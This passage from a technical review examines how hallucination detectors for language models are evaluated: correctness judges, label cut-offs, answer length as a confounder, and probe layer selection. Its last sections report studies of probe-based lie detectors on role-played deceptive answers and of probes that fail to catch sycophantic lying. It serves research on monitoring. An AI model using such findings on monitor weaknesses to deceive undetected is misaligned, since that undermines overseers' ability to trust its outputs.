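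Perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584, reported as a drop of 45.9%, is the most striking figure in the table and one of the least reliable. The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* also gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flagged answers that are truly wrong across decision thresholds. A detector that ranks answers at random scores close to the overall share of wrong answers, which was 92% by the ROUGE labels. Semantic entropy scored 0.956 on these answers, but perplexity scored only 0.664. A detector with an AUROC of 0.852 ranks wrong answers above right ones in about 85% of pairs, so it could not score this far below random. The most likely explanation is that perplexity ranked Mistral's answers the wrong way round and the AUROC calculation reversed the score. None of the AUROCs in the paper's tables is below 0.5, which fits that explanation. The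 paper also gives two different results for Mistral's perplexity on SQuAD, 0.516 in one table and 0.842 in another. The results for semantic entropy and EigenScore show neither problem and are enough to show that the judge matters.

Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly when judged by ROUGE and 39.0% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. Adding five worked examples with short answers to the prompt raised the ROUGE figure to 20.9% but lowered the GPT-4o-mini figure to 35.8%. The examples evidently taught Mistral to write answers in the same form as the reference answers, without teaching it more facts. EigenScore's AUROCs under ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini also moved closer together, to 0.789 and 0.686 respectively.

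GPT-4o-mini could label an answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. With the five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions (19%). A reply of "I don't know" makes no false claim, so a detector is arguably right to give it a low score, but the evaluation treats that score as an error. Li and colleagues excluded refusals from OpenHalDet. Whether to exclude refusals or count them as hallucinations is a Type N choice in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, because the two rules measure different things.

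### Two hundred answers checked by people

If ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagree this often, someone has to find out which is closer to the truth. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. GPT-4o-mini reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.723 with the human labels and ROUGE 0.142. The paper reports rates and no counts, but the following counts reproduce all of its rates:

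| | Labelled wrong | Of these, wrong according to people | Labelled right | Of these, right according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 33 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 109 | 106 |

Human reviewers found 70 wrong answers. ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini each caught 67 of them, but ROUGE also marked 100 right answers as wrong, compared with 24 for GPT-4o-mini. One passage of the paper mistakenly says that ROUGE misses many hallucinations but is usually right when it flags one. The paper's own figures contradict this.

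In the formula for random errors, the accuracy of the labels gives a $q_W + q_R - 1$ of 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for ROUGE. If the errors were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71 under GPT-4o-mini and 0.59 under ROUGE. But EigenScore's actual AUROC on the full set of Mistral's NQ-Open answers was higher under ROUGE (0.873) than under GPT-4o-mini (0.669). ROUGE's false alarms must have fallen mainly on answers that EigenScore also scored highly.

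The kappas of 0.723 and 0.142 do not describe ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two judges conflict. The judges did agree on some of the 200 answers, including at least 58 that both marked as wrong. Answers on which two different methods agree are usually easy, and an ordinary sample would contain more of them, so both judges would probably come closer to the human labels there.

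Santilli and colleagues sampled answers at random, so their study is better evidence on that point. They took 150 answers by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and collected four human labels for every answer. A larger Qwen model prompted as a judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to tell whether two texts agree, came closest to the human labels. ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference appears in the answer, came next. Most of the other commonly used word-overlap and embedding scores agreed poorly with the human labels, and at some cut-offs not at all.

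### Where to set the label cut-off

Word-overlap and embedding scores need a label cut-off, and published evaluations differ in where they put it, as Santilli and colleagues found when they tabulated the values:

| Score | What it compares | Published cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (F1) | longest sequence of shared words | 0.5, or several from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | shared single words | several from 0.1 to 1.0 |
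| SQuAD F1 | shared words in any order | 0.3 |
| SentenceBERT | embeddings of the two texts | 0.9 |
| AlignScore | agreement according to a trained model | 0.5 |

Researchers seem to have copied cut-offs from paper to paper without testing them on each new combination of model and prompt. The table lists a cut-off of 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues, but their paper uses 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* cites Farquhar and colleagues for its ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, but according to the table, Farquhar and colleagues applied that value to SQuAD F1, a different overlap score.

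Three answers that *The Illusion of Progress* gives as examples of ROUGE's failures show why no value is safe. The scores here follow from the definition of ROUGE-L:

| Reference | Model's answer | True label | ROUGE-L | At 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | right | 0.15 | right | wrong | wrong |
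| 24 episodes | "23 episodes." | wrong | 0.50 | right | right | wrong |
| Relief | "Elevation" | right | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

No cut-off accepts the sentence about Jane Austen and also rejects the wrong number of episodes. The third question asks for something a topographic map shows. The paper treats the answer "Elevation" as equivalent to the reference answer, but every cut-off rejects it.

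The best cut-off also depends on how long a model's answers are. If the reference is one word and a correct answer of $n$ words contains it, ROUGE-L is $2/(n+1)$. A cut-off of 0.5 then accepts correct answers of up to two words, 0.3 accepts up to five, and 0.1 accepts up to eighteen. A researcher who sets the cut-off at 0.3 for a model that writes short answers and keeps it for one that writes long answers unintentionally changes what counts as a hallucination.

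Santilli and colleagues varied the cut-off for marking an answer right and measured agreement with their annotators. For ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT, agreement was highly sensitive to the cut-off, and the best value differed between datasets. A badly placed cut-off gave nearly every answer the same label. Something close to this happened in *The Illusion of Progress*, where ROUGE marked only 5.8% of Mistral's SQuAD answers right. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so every comparison used one of only about 240 answers marked right.

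ROUGE ranks answers fairly well, and more of the trouble comes from applying a fixed cut-off, which discards much of that information. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports how well the raw scores separate the answers that GPT-4o-mini labels right from those it labels wrong, using AUROC, which needs no cut-off on the score. Averaged over the three datasets, ROUGE reached 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, higher than the four alternatives tested. One of these, BERTScore, which compares embeddings, reached 0.769 and 0.730.

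AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall were much less sensitive to the cut-off. Recall ignores extra words, so at a cut-off of 1 it counts "Fado is the national music of Portugal" as correct when the reference answer is "Portugal". It would also count "Fado comes from Portugal, Spain or Italy" as correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this by listing several candidate answers.

Researchers may make some choices unknowingly through the software they use. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU, which count shared sequences of words, returns zero when the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. An answer of "Portugal" therefore scores zero even when the reference is also "Portugal". Most of the reference answers in their datasets had only one or two words.

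### Choosing a judge to suit the detector

With this many judges and cut-offs available, a researcher could try several and keep whichever makes a favoured detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately to measure how much it would help. They compared 14 detectors, including two that only measure length, by how often each finished in the top three across their question-answering experiments. They calculated a reference figure by averaging over many language-model judges, then chose the correctness judge and settings that gave the best result for each detector separately.

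| Detector | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| EigenScore | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |

Perplexity went from rarely doing well to finishing in the top three nearly half the time, and 13 of the 14 detectors improved. The two columns seem to cover different numbers of experiments, because the reference figures are all multiples of one sixteenth and several of the others, including perplexity's 0.444, are not. Some of the gain may come from that difference.

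A team can benefit from a favourable judge without searching for one. Suppose ten teams each develop a different detector and evaluate it with whichever accepted judge they know best. The detectors that happened to be scored by a favourable judge look stronger, and their results get published and cited. A reader who compares AUROCs across papers then mistakes a difference between judges for a difference between detectors.

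The problem is smaller, but still present, when everyone uses language-model judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues had 14 judge runs label the same answers and computed an AUROC from each run's labels. Depending on the dataset and model, the standard deviation of a single judge's AUROC reached 0.04, so two equally careful researchers could report 0.72 and 0.80 for the same detector on the same answers. If ten judges had independent errors of this size, reporting only the highest AUROC would inflate the result by about 0.06 on average. Averaging over several judges reduces the spread.

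The figure is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. First, the judges included both small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and far larger ones. Part of the spread therefore comes from differences in judge quality, which a researcher could avoid by leaving out the weak judges. Second, a poor judge tends to lower every detector's AUROC, so the difference between two detectors under one judge should vary less than either AUROC does. This is a reason never to compare a new detector's AUROC with another detector's AUROC copied from a different paper.

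### How good language-model judges are

The case for using a language model as the judge is strong for short factual answers. Language-model judges agreed most closely with people in both of the human studies above. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested six groups of metrics on four datasets and 37 language models, and found that many metrics fail to match human judgments and that evaluation with GPT-4 did best overall. Santilli and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors changed less across the judges that agreed best with people. Cost is no longer much of an objection, since Ielanskyi and colleagues paid about 40 dollars for all their judge calls.

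These judges still make errors, and some of the errors depend on the wording of the instructions. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared two prompts, one to check whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference answer, and one to check whether it is correct, with the reference answer given as an example. The same model sometimes gave different labels under the two prompts, while the sampling temperature made little difference.

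The prompt mattered most on COLLIE, a set of tasks where a model must write text that meets stated constraints. A program can check the constraints exactly, so the true labels are known. Two texts can meet the same constraints but otherwise have nothing in common, so a judge that looks for matching meaning will reject good answers. Only the largest judges, using the second prompt, ranked the detectors in an order related to the one the true labels give. A judge that works for trivia questions may therefore not work for this kind of task.

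Researchers also have to turn the judge's reply into a label. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the word "yes" appeared anywhere in the reply. The GPT-4o-mini prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* first tells the model to answer the question as briefly as possible. Only the four graded examples that follow, two of which are refusals, show that the task is to grade an answer. Another team could reasonably have written a clearer instruction or chosen other examples, and nobody has measured how much this would have changed the paper's AUROCs.

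A judge that compares answers with a reference reproduces the reference's mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious labelling problems in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the list of accepted answers consists largely of names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference reads "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat". A third asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". The prompted judges in these experiments are models from 2024, and newer ones may well match answers to references more accurately, but no judge can reliably label answers to questions with faults like these.

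Checking the judge against human annotators doesn't reveal this problem either. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore what they knew and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. This is a sensible way to test a judge that is meant to compare the two texts, but when a reference is false, the annotators and the judge can agree perfectly and both mislabel the answer.

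Another risk arises when the same language model serves as the judge and as part of the detector. P(True) and one version of SelfCheckGPT both use a language model to assess answers. If that model has learned a common misconception, the detector gives the false answer a low hallucination score. The same model, used as the judge, may then mark the answer correct, so the evaluation counts the detector's mistake as a success. Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors, but they don't measure it. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is an easy precaution, though models trained on similar text may share some misconceptions.

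Probes are trained on labelled answers, so they can learn the errors of the judge that labelled them. If the labels came from ROUGE, the probe learns to predict the scores ROUGE would give, and testing it against ROUGE then rewards it for reproducing ROUGE's mistakes. Santilli and colleagues trained one set of probes on labels from a language-model judge and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall, and how the probes compared with other detectors changed sharply with the judge used for testing. Anyone reporting a probe's AUROC should name both the judge that labelled the training data and the one that labelled the test data.

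Researchers measure all these judges against human labels, which also vary. The annotators for *The Illusion of Progress* reached a kappa of 0.799, and two annotators of the SelfCheckGPT sentences reached 0.748. If half the answers are wrong and two annotators err independently at the same rate, a kappa of 0.80 means that each mislabels about 5% of the answers. By the formula for random errors, labels from one such annotator would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.77. A majority vote among three would bring the error rate below 1%, but only if their mistakes were independent, and people tend to mislabel answers to the same ambiguous questions.

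## Answer length as a hidden common cause

A *shared bias* is a property of an answer that influences both the detector's score and the correctness judge's errors. It makes the two agree for reasons unrelated to truth, which inflates the detector's AUROC. Answer length is the most closely studied shared bias.

### How length affects scores and labels

The detector negative sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and reverses the sign. Each probability is below 1, so every extra token raises the score. If a model is equally sure of every token and gives each a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer has a probability of 0.28. Semantic entropy uses the same product unless the researcher normalises it for length.

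Averaging an uncertainty score over tokens doesn't remove its dependence on length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that the perplexity of translations, summaries and maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B fell as the outputs got longer. Translation quality hardly varied with length, so better quality can't explain the trend for translations.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the correlation between each detector's score and answer length:

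| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |

Mistral's longer answers had lower perplexity scores. ROUGE tends to label long answers as incorrect, so this fits the earlier suspicion that perplexity ranked Mistral's answers in reverse order.

If wrong answers tend to be longer, any good detector will correlate with length to some degree, so the correlation alone does not prove that a detector measures length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checks for this with a confidence score taken from a single answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the score's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Removing the linear effect of correctness brought it to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the same adjustment only moved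 Llama's correlation from −0.23 to −0.18. EigenScore's correlations with length are far too high for this explanation. EigenScore and length each separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of around 0.7, and this shared link to correctness would on its own produce a correlation of roughly 0.1.

Length also affects the labels, because each extra word lowers a correct answer's ROUGE-L score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the 0.3 cut-off, whether or not they were correct. Santilli and colleagues plotted the judges' scores against length for answers on which all their annotators agreed. ROUGE-L F1 was higher for short answers, while AlignScore and the prompted Qwen judge distinguished correct from incorrect answers regardless of length. However, in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a language-model judge's errors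 correlated weakly with length (0.17).

### What the proof establishes

Santilli and colleagues split the measured AUROC by the true status of the two answers in each pair:

$$A' = \sum_{u,v} P(u \mid \text{labelled wrong})\; P(v \mid \text{labelled right})\; C_{uv}$$

Here $u$ is the true status (right or wrong) of the answer labelled wrong, $v$ is the true status of the answer labelled right, and $C_{uv}$ is the chance that the first answer has the higher score. If the judge errs at random, the four values of $C_{uv}$ are $A$, 0.5, 0.5 and $1-A$, as in the earlier table, and the expected ranking stays the same.

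With a shared bias, the label predicts the score even among answers with the same true status. If the judge is more likely to mark an answer wrong when the detector gives it a high score, all four values of $C_{uv}$ are higher than under random error, and so is the measured AUROC. The size of the increase depends on how strongly each detector's score follows the biasing property, and testing more questions will not remove the increase.

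Santilli and colleagues conclude that such a bias pushes the measured AUROC above the true one. Their derivation shows only that the measured AUROC exceeds the value that random errors of the same size would give. For any useful detector, that value is below the true AUROC, so a weak shared bias may offset only part of the drop that random errors would cause.

A strong common cause can make a worthless detector look good. Suppose a model answers 100 questions whose reference answers are single words. Half of its answers have three words and half have nine, and length is unrelated to correctness. Correct answers contain the reference word and wrong ones don't. The judge is ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. A correct three-word answer scores 0.5 and passes, while a correct nine-word answer scores 0.2 and fails.

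| Answer length | Truly right | Truly wrong | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 9 words | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

A detector that scores each answer by its word count has an AUROC of 0.5 with the true labels. With the ROUGE labels, 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs contain one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right. The answer labelled wrong is longer in 1,250 of them and ties in the other 625. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,250 + 312.5)/1,875 = 0.83.

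By comparison, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 might have scores that do not depend on length. The judge's errors are then random with respect to its scores. Two thirds of the "wrong" labels and all of the "right" labels are accurate, so the detector's expected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.63. Under the judge's labels, the word counter scores 0.20 higher than this working detector.

### Rankings under seven judges

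Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in real evaluations. They scored answers by four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They computed the AUROCs of eight detectors under seven correctness judges, keeping everything else fixed, and averaged them over models and datasets. As baselines, they added two scores that measure only the answer's length, one in tokens and one in characters.

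The detectors' ranking changed with the judge. Negative sequence probability, perplexity and probes moved the most. The two length baselines were competitive with the real detectors under the word-overlap and embedding judges but came last under the language-model judges.

The 450 answers labelled by people help show which ranking to believe. The length baselines did well only under judges that agreed poorly with people, so most of their apparent success probably came from bias in the judges' labels. The same bias may explain why negative sequence probability ranked highly in an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph.

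### Length as a rival to real detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* tests three length baselines: the length of a single answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three datasets, computed with ROUGE labels before the arrow and GPT-4o-mini labels after it.

| Model and prompt | Length of one answer | Mean length of ten | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
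|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.751 → 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.731 → 0.721 | 0.761 → 0.747 | 0.742 → 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.864 → 0.645 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 → 0.693 | 0.821 → 0.713 | 0.760 → 0.694 | 0.750 → 0.732 |

With ROUGE labels and no examples in the prompt, the length of one answer beat every detector in the study on both models. With GPT-4o-mini labels, it lost that lead but stayed well above chance. Mean length came close to EigenScore in all four rows and beat it in one, 0.713 to 0.694. On average, semantic entropy beat all three length baselines, so the paper's claim that length can match or exceed semantic entropy holds only on some individual datasets. On SQuAD with Mistral and five examples, for instance, mean length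 reached 0.705 and semantic entropy 0.698.

The researchers also lengthened Mistral's answers without adding any information, by duplicating sentences, and measured the AUROC with ROUGE labels:

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

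Repeating an answer doesn't change whether it is true, so it shouldn't change the answer's label, but with ROUGE it can. A correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.5, but the same answer written twice scores 0.29 and falls below the cut-off.

The paper does not name the detector in this experiment, though the starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity. Repeating text also changes perplexity, because a model assigns higher probability to words that have just appeared. The gains may therefore come from the labels, the scores or both. Running the same test with GPT-4o-mini labels would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such run.

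### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Under language-model judges, length came last in one study and stayed competitive in the other. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Santilli and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | one "brief but complete sentence" | answer "as briefly as possible" |
| Length baselines | tokens or characters in one answer | length of one answer, and mean and standard deviation over ten |
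| Language-model judges | Qwen2.5-72B, AlignScore | GPT-4o-mini |
| SQuAD questions | with the passage | without the passage |

Part of the conflict disappears when the baselines match. The comparable measure in *The Illusion of Progress* is the length of one answer. For Llama with five examples, its AUROC of 0.671 was below those of perplexity, both entropies and EigenScore, much as in the other study. It did better only for Mistral, where it beat perplexity (0.635) and length-normalised entropy (0.659). The two baselines that use ten samples measure more than length. If a model answers "Paris" ten times, the standard deviation of the lengths is zero, and if it gives ten different answers, their lengths will usually differ. The standard deviation is therefore a crude consistency check, and it reached an AUROC of 0.751 for Llama with five examples.

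The instructions probably matter too. A model that must write a full sentence often restates the question, so the length of its answer depends largely on the question's wording. A model told to be brief can answer "Paris" when it has the answer and write more when it doesn't.

Refusals make this difference larger. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", and *The Illusion of Progress* counts it as a hallucination. With five examples in the prompt, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's supposed hallucinations on both NQ-Open and SQuAD. Adding the examples raised refusals from 139 to 692 on NQ-Open and from 447 to 924 on SQuAD, and the AUROC of answer length rose by about 0.07 on each. On TriviaQA, where Llama refused only 95 questions, the AUROC fell by 0.05. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC of answer length also rose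 for Mistral on TriviaQA, with only 11 refusals.

Both studies used Mistral-7B v0.3 and questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Running that model with each instruction and scoring the answers with and without refusals would show how much each difference contributes.

### When longer answers really are worse

One defense of length-based scores is that length may be a real sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests two reasons for this but tests neither: models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and an early mistake leads to further ones.

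The best evidence for the reply comes from human labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 detectors with a token count. One of its datasets was RAGTruth, in which annotators marked every passage of an answer that the supplied documents did not support. Among answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any detector.

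RAGTruth counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage, so longer answers would qualify more often even if the model made errors at the same rate per sentence. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of eighteen-sentence answers would contain one.

Labeling answers by their share of errors largely removes the effect of length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses long answers from the LongFact++ dataset and counts an answer as hallucinated when at least 10% of its checked items are unsupported. Length alone predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.586 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.517 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

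How well length predicts hallucination also depends on the type of question. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of models that interpret chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.782 over all answers but 0.449 on narrow questions with uniformly short answers. Agnimo and colleagues also asked about things that do not exist, where the right response is to say so. The token count reached 0.87 for the larger Llama 2, presumably because a refusal is shorter than an invented description. Length also predicts the label in *The Illusion of Progress*, but there refusals are long and count as wrong.

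### Comparing answers of similar length

A length-controlled evaluation asks whether a detector can tell right from wrong among answers of about the same length. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, sort the answers into equally large bins by length, remove any remaining linear effect of length on the scores within each bin, and average the AUROCs of the bins:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{|W_b|\,|R_b|}{\sum_{b'} |W_{b'}|\,|R_{b'}|}$$

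$W_b$ and $R_b$ are the wrong and right answers in bin $b$, so bins with more wrong–right pairs get more weight. Controlling for length this way lowered the AUROC of the attention-based detectors tested by up to 0.28.

In the example with 100 answers, controlling for length would lower the word counter's score from 0.83 to 0.5. The other detector's score would rise from 0.63 to its true value of 0.70, but only because the nine-word answers all have the same label, so they form no pairs and drop out. Length control doesn't correct wrong labels, so any mistakes a judge makes among answers of equal length remain.

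Pairing answers by length also requires right and wrong answers of similar length. On HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies its own true and false answers, almost none of the shortest answers are hallucinated and nearly all of the longest are. Most of the usable pairs therefore come from the middle of the range. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) instead selects right and wrong answers from the same length bins before testing any detector. In the selected sets, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530, so a detector that scores clearly higher must be using something other than length.

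Raw and length-controlled AUROCs suit different purposes. Length can help someone decide which answers to send to a human checker if it predicts errors in their own system, but a claim that a detector measures a model's uncertainty requires evidence that it does better than a word count. When Agnimo and colleagues compared RAGTruth answers within the same fifth by length, the token count's mean AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Sequence probability kept an AUROC of at least 0.64 in every fifth of Mistral's answers but fell to about chance or below on both Llama models. *The Illusion of Progress* reports no length-controlled AUROCs, so it is unclear how much of EigenScore's AUROC of 0.694 for Mistral is due to length.

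## Which layer, token and probe design to use

Correctness judges and answer length matter for every kind of detector, but a researcher who builds a probe must also choose which activations it reads. A language model computes a separate activation vector for every token in every layer, so a 32-layer model produces 640 vectors for a 20-token answer, and most probes read only one.

The researcher therefore picks a layer and a token position. The position may be the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, the last token of the answer, or the token that holds the exact answer ("Portugal" in the fado sentence). Some probes read the average over all answer tokens instead. The researcher also picks a classifier, usually logistic regression or a small neural network. Logistic regression learns one weight per activation and adds up the weighted activations. Training usually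 includes L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of activations for answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, $w$ is the vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. A smaller $C$ means stronger regularisation. In a mid-sized model, each $h_i$ contains about 4,000 activations, but researchers often have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers, so a weakly regularised probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data.

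### Choosing on test data, on validation data or in advance

The simplest procedure is to train a probe on every layer, test them all and report the best result. Aiersilan (2026) did this in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision. Each dataset had 400 items, with about 80 used to calculate each AUROC. The best linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000.

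Picking the highest of 33 test results (29 for the Qwen model) exaggerates the AUROC, but by only about 0.02 under the earlier formula if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset. Some of that drop may come from removing this exaggeration rather than from using a worse layer.

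A safer procedure compares the layers on validation data, which the researcher sets aside from the training set. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did this by cross-validation. They trained each layer's probe on four fifths of the training data, measured its AUROC on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served once. They then averaged the predictions of the five best layers. The table gives AUROCs on three datasets of prewritten answers, averaged over three models:

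| Layer | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogues | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Middle | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Best single layer in hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
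| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Five best by cross-validation, averaged | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

A researcher would gain almost nothing here by using the test data to make these choices, because cross-validation did as well. Nested cross-validation, which keeps selection and testing separate, changed the estimates by at most 0.010.

The researcher can also fix the layer before seeing any results. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) read the layers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the network's depth in all twelve models they tested. They also tested single-layer probes at other depths. On HaluBench, a question-answering benchmark, the AUROC was 0.741 at 20% of the depth and 0.898 at 85%. Using all four layers gave an AUROC 0.017 higher than the best single layer.

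They held out a fifth of HaluBench's 500 answers for testing. An AUROC near 0.9 from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.03, so the drop at 20% is far too large to be chance, but the gain of 0.017 may well be. Fixing the depth in advance prevents researchers from picking one that does well on the test data by luck, but the depth they fix can still be a poor choice, as 20% would have been here.

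### Tuning several choices at once

Testing every combination of layer, token, classifier and regularisation soon requires a lot of compute. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tuned their probe in stages. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, and true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical.

1. They trained logistic regression on the average token at every fifth layer and kept the five best layers.
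2. On those five layers, they compared three classifiers, three ways of using the tokens (last, average, or every token as a separate example), and training with and without rescaled activations.
3. With the classifier and token rule settled, they tried six strengths of regularisation.

This staged search takes about 112 comparisons (16 + 90 + 6), whereas a full grid would take up to 1,728. However, it could miss the best combination, because the layers that suit the average token may not suit the last token. Keeping five layers after the first stage reduces that risk. The search ended at layer 33 with logistic regression on the average token.

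At each stage of tuning, Ying and colleagues maximised the AUROC of probes trained on one type of statement and tested on another. Their main results include the same pairs of statement types on the same data, so those AUROCs are probably slightly too high. They also found that the probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The tuning didn't use the sycophancy data, so it can't have inflated those scores, but it may have lowered them if a different layer suits sycophancy better.

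### Validation data that mislead

Validation protects against choosing a probe that did well by luck, but it only helps if the validation data test what users need the probe to do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. It tested probes meant to detect lies, defined as statements that contradict what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant. The test answers came from models told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

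For each probe, the researchers set aside part of its training data for validation and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on it. In Llama 3.3 70B, this was usually a layer between 18 and 34, but for two probes taken from earlier work it was layers 4 and 5. The researchers judged these too early and instead used layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play. They say that selecting layers this way gave the two probes an advantage, and they report results for both sets of layers.

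One of the two probes, RepE, is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other, Self-Description, is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?" AUROC here is the probability that a true answer ranks as more truthful than a false one.

| Probe | Layer | Answers under the prompts that produced them | Both answers under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
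|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| RepE | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Self-Description | 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.505 |
| Self-Description | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it. Moving RepE from layer 4 to layer 22 raised its AUROC on the answers in the third column by 0.217, but moved its compliance test result from chance to strongly reversed. At layer 22, the probe's score seems to track obedience to instructions at least as much as truth. In the third column, every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can do well there without tracking truth at all. Self-Description at layer 36 separates these answers well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.804 on them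 and 0.044 on the compliance test.

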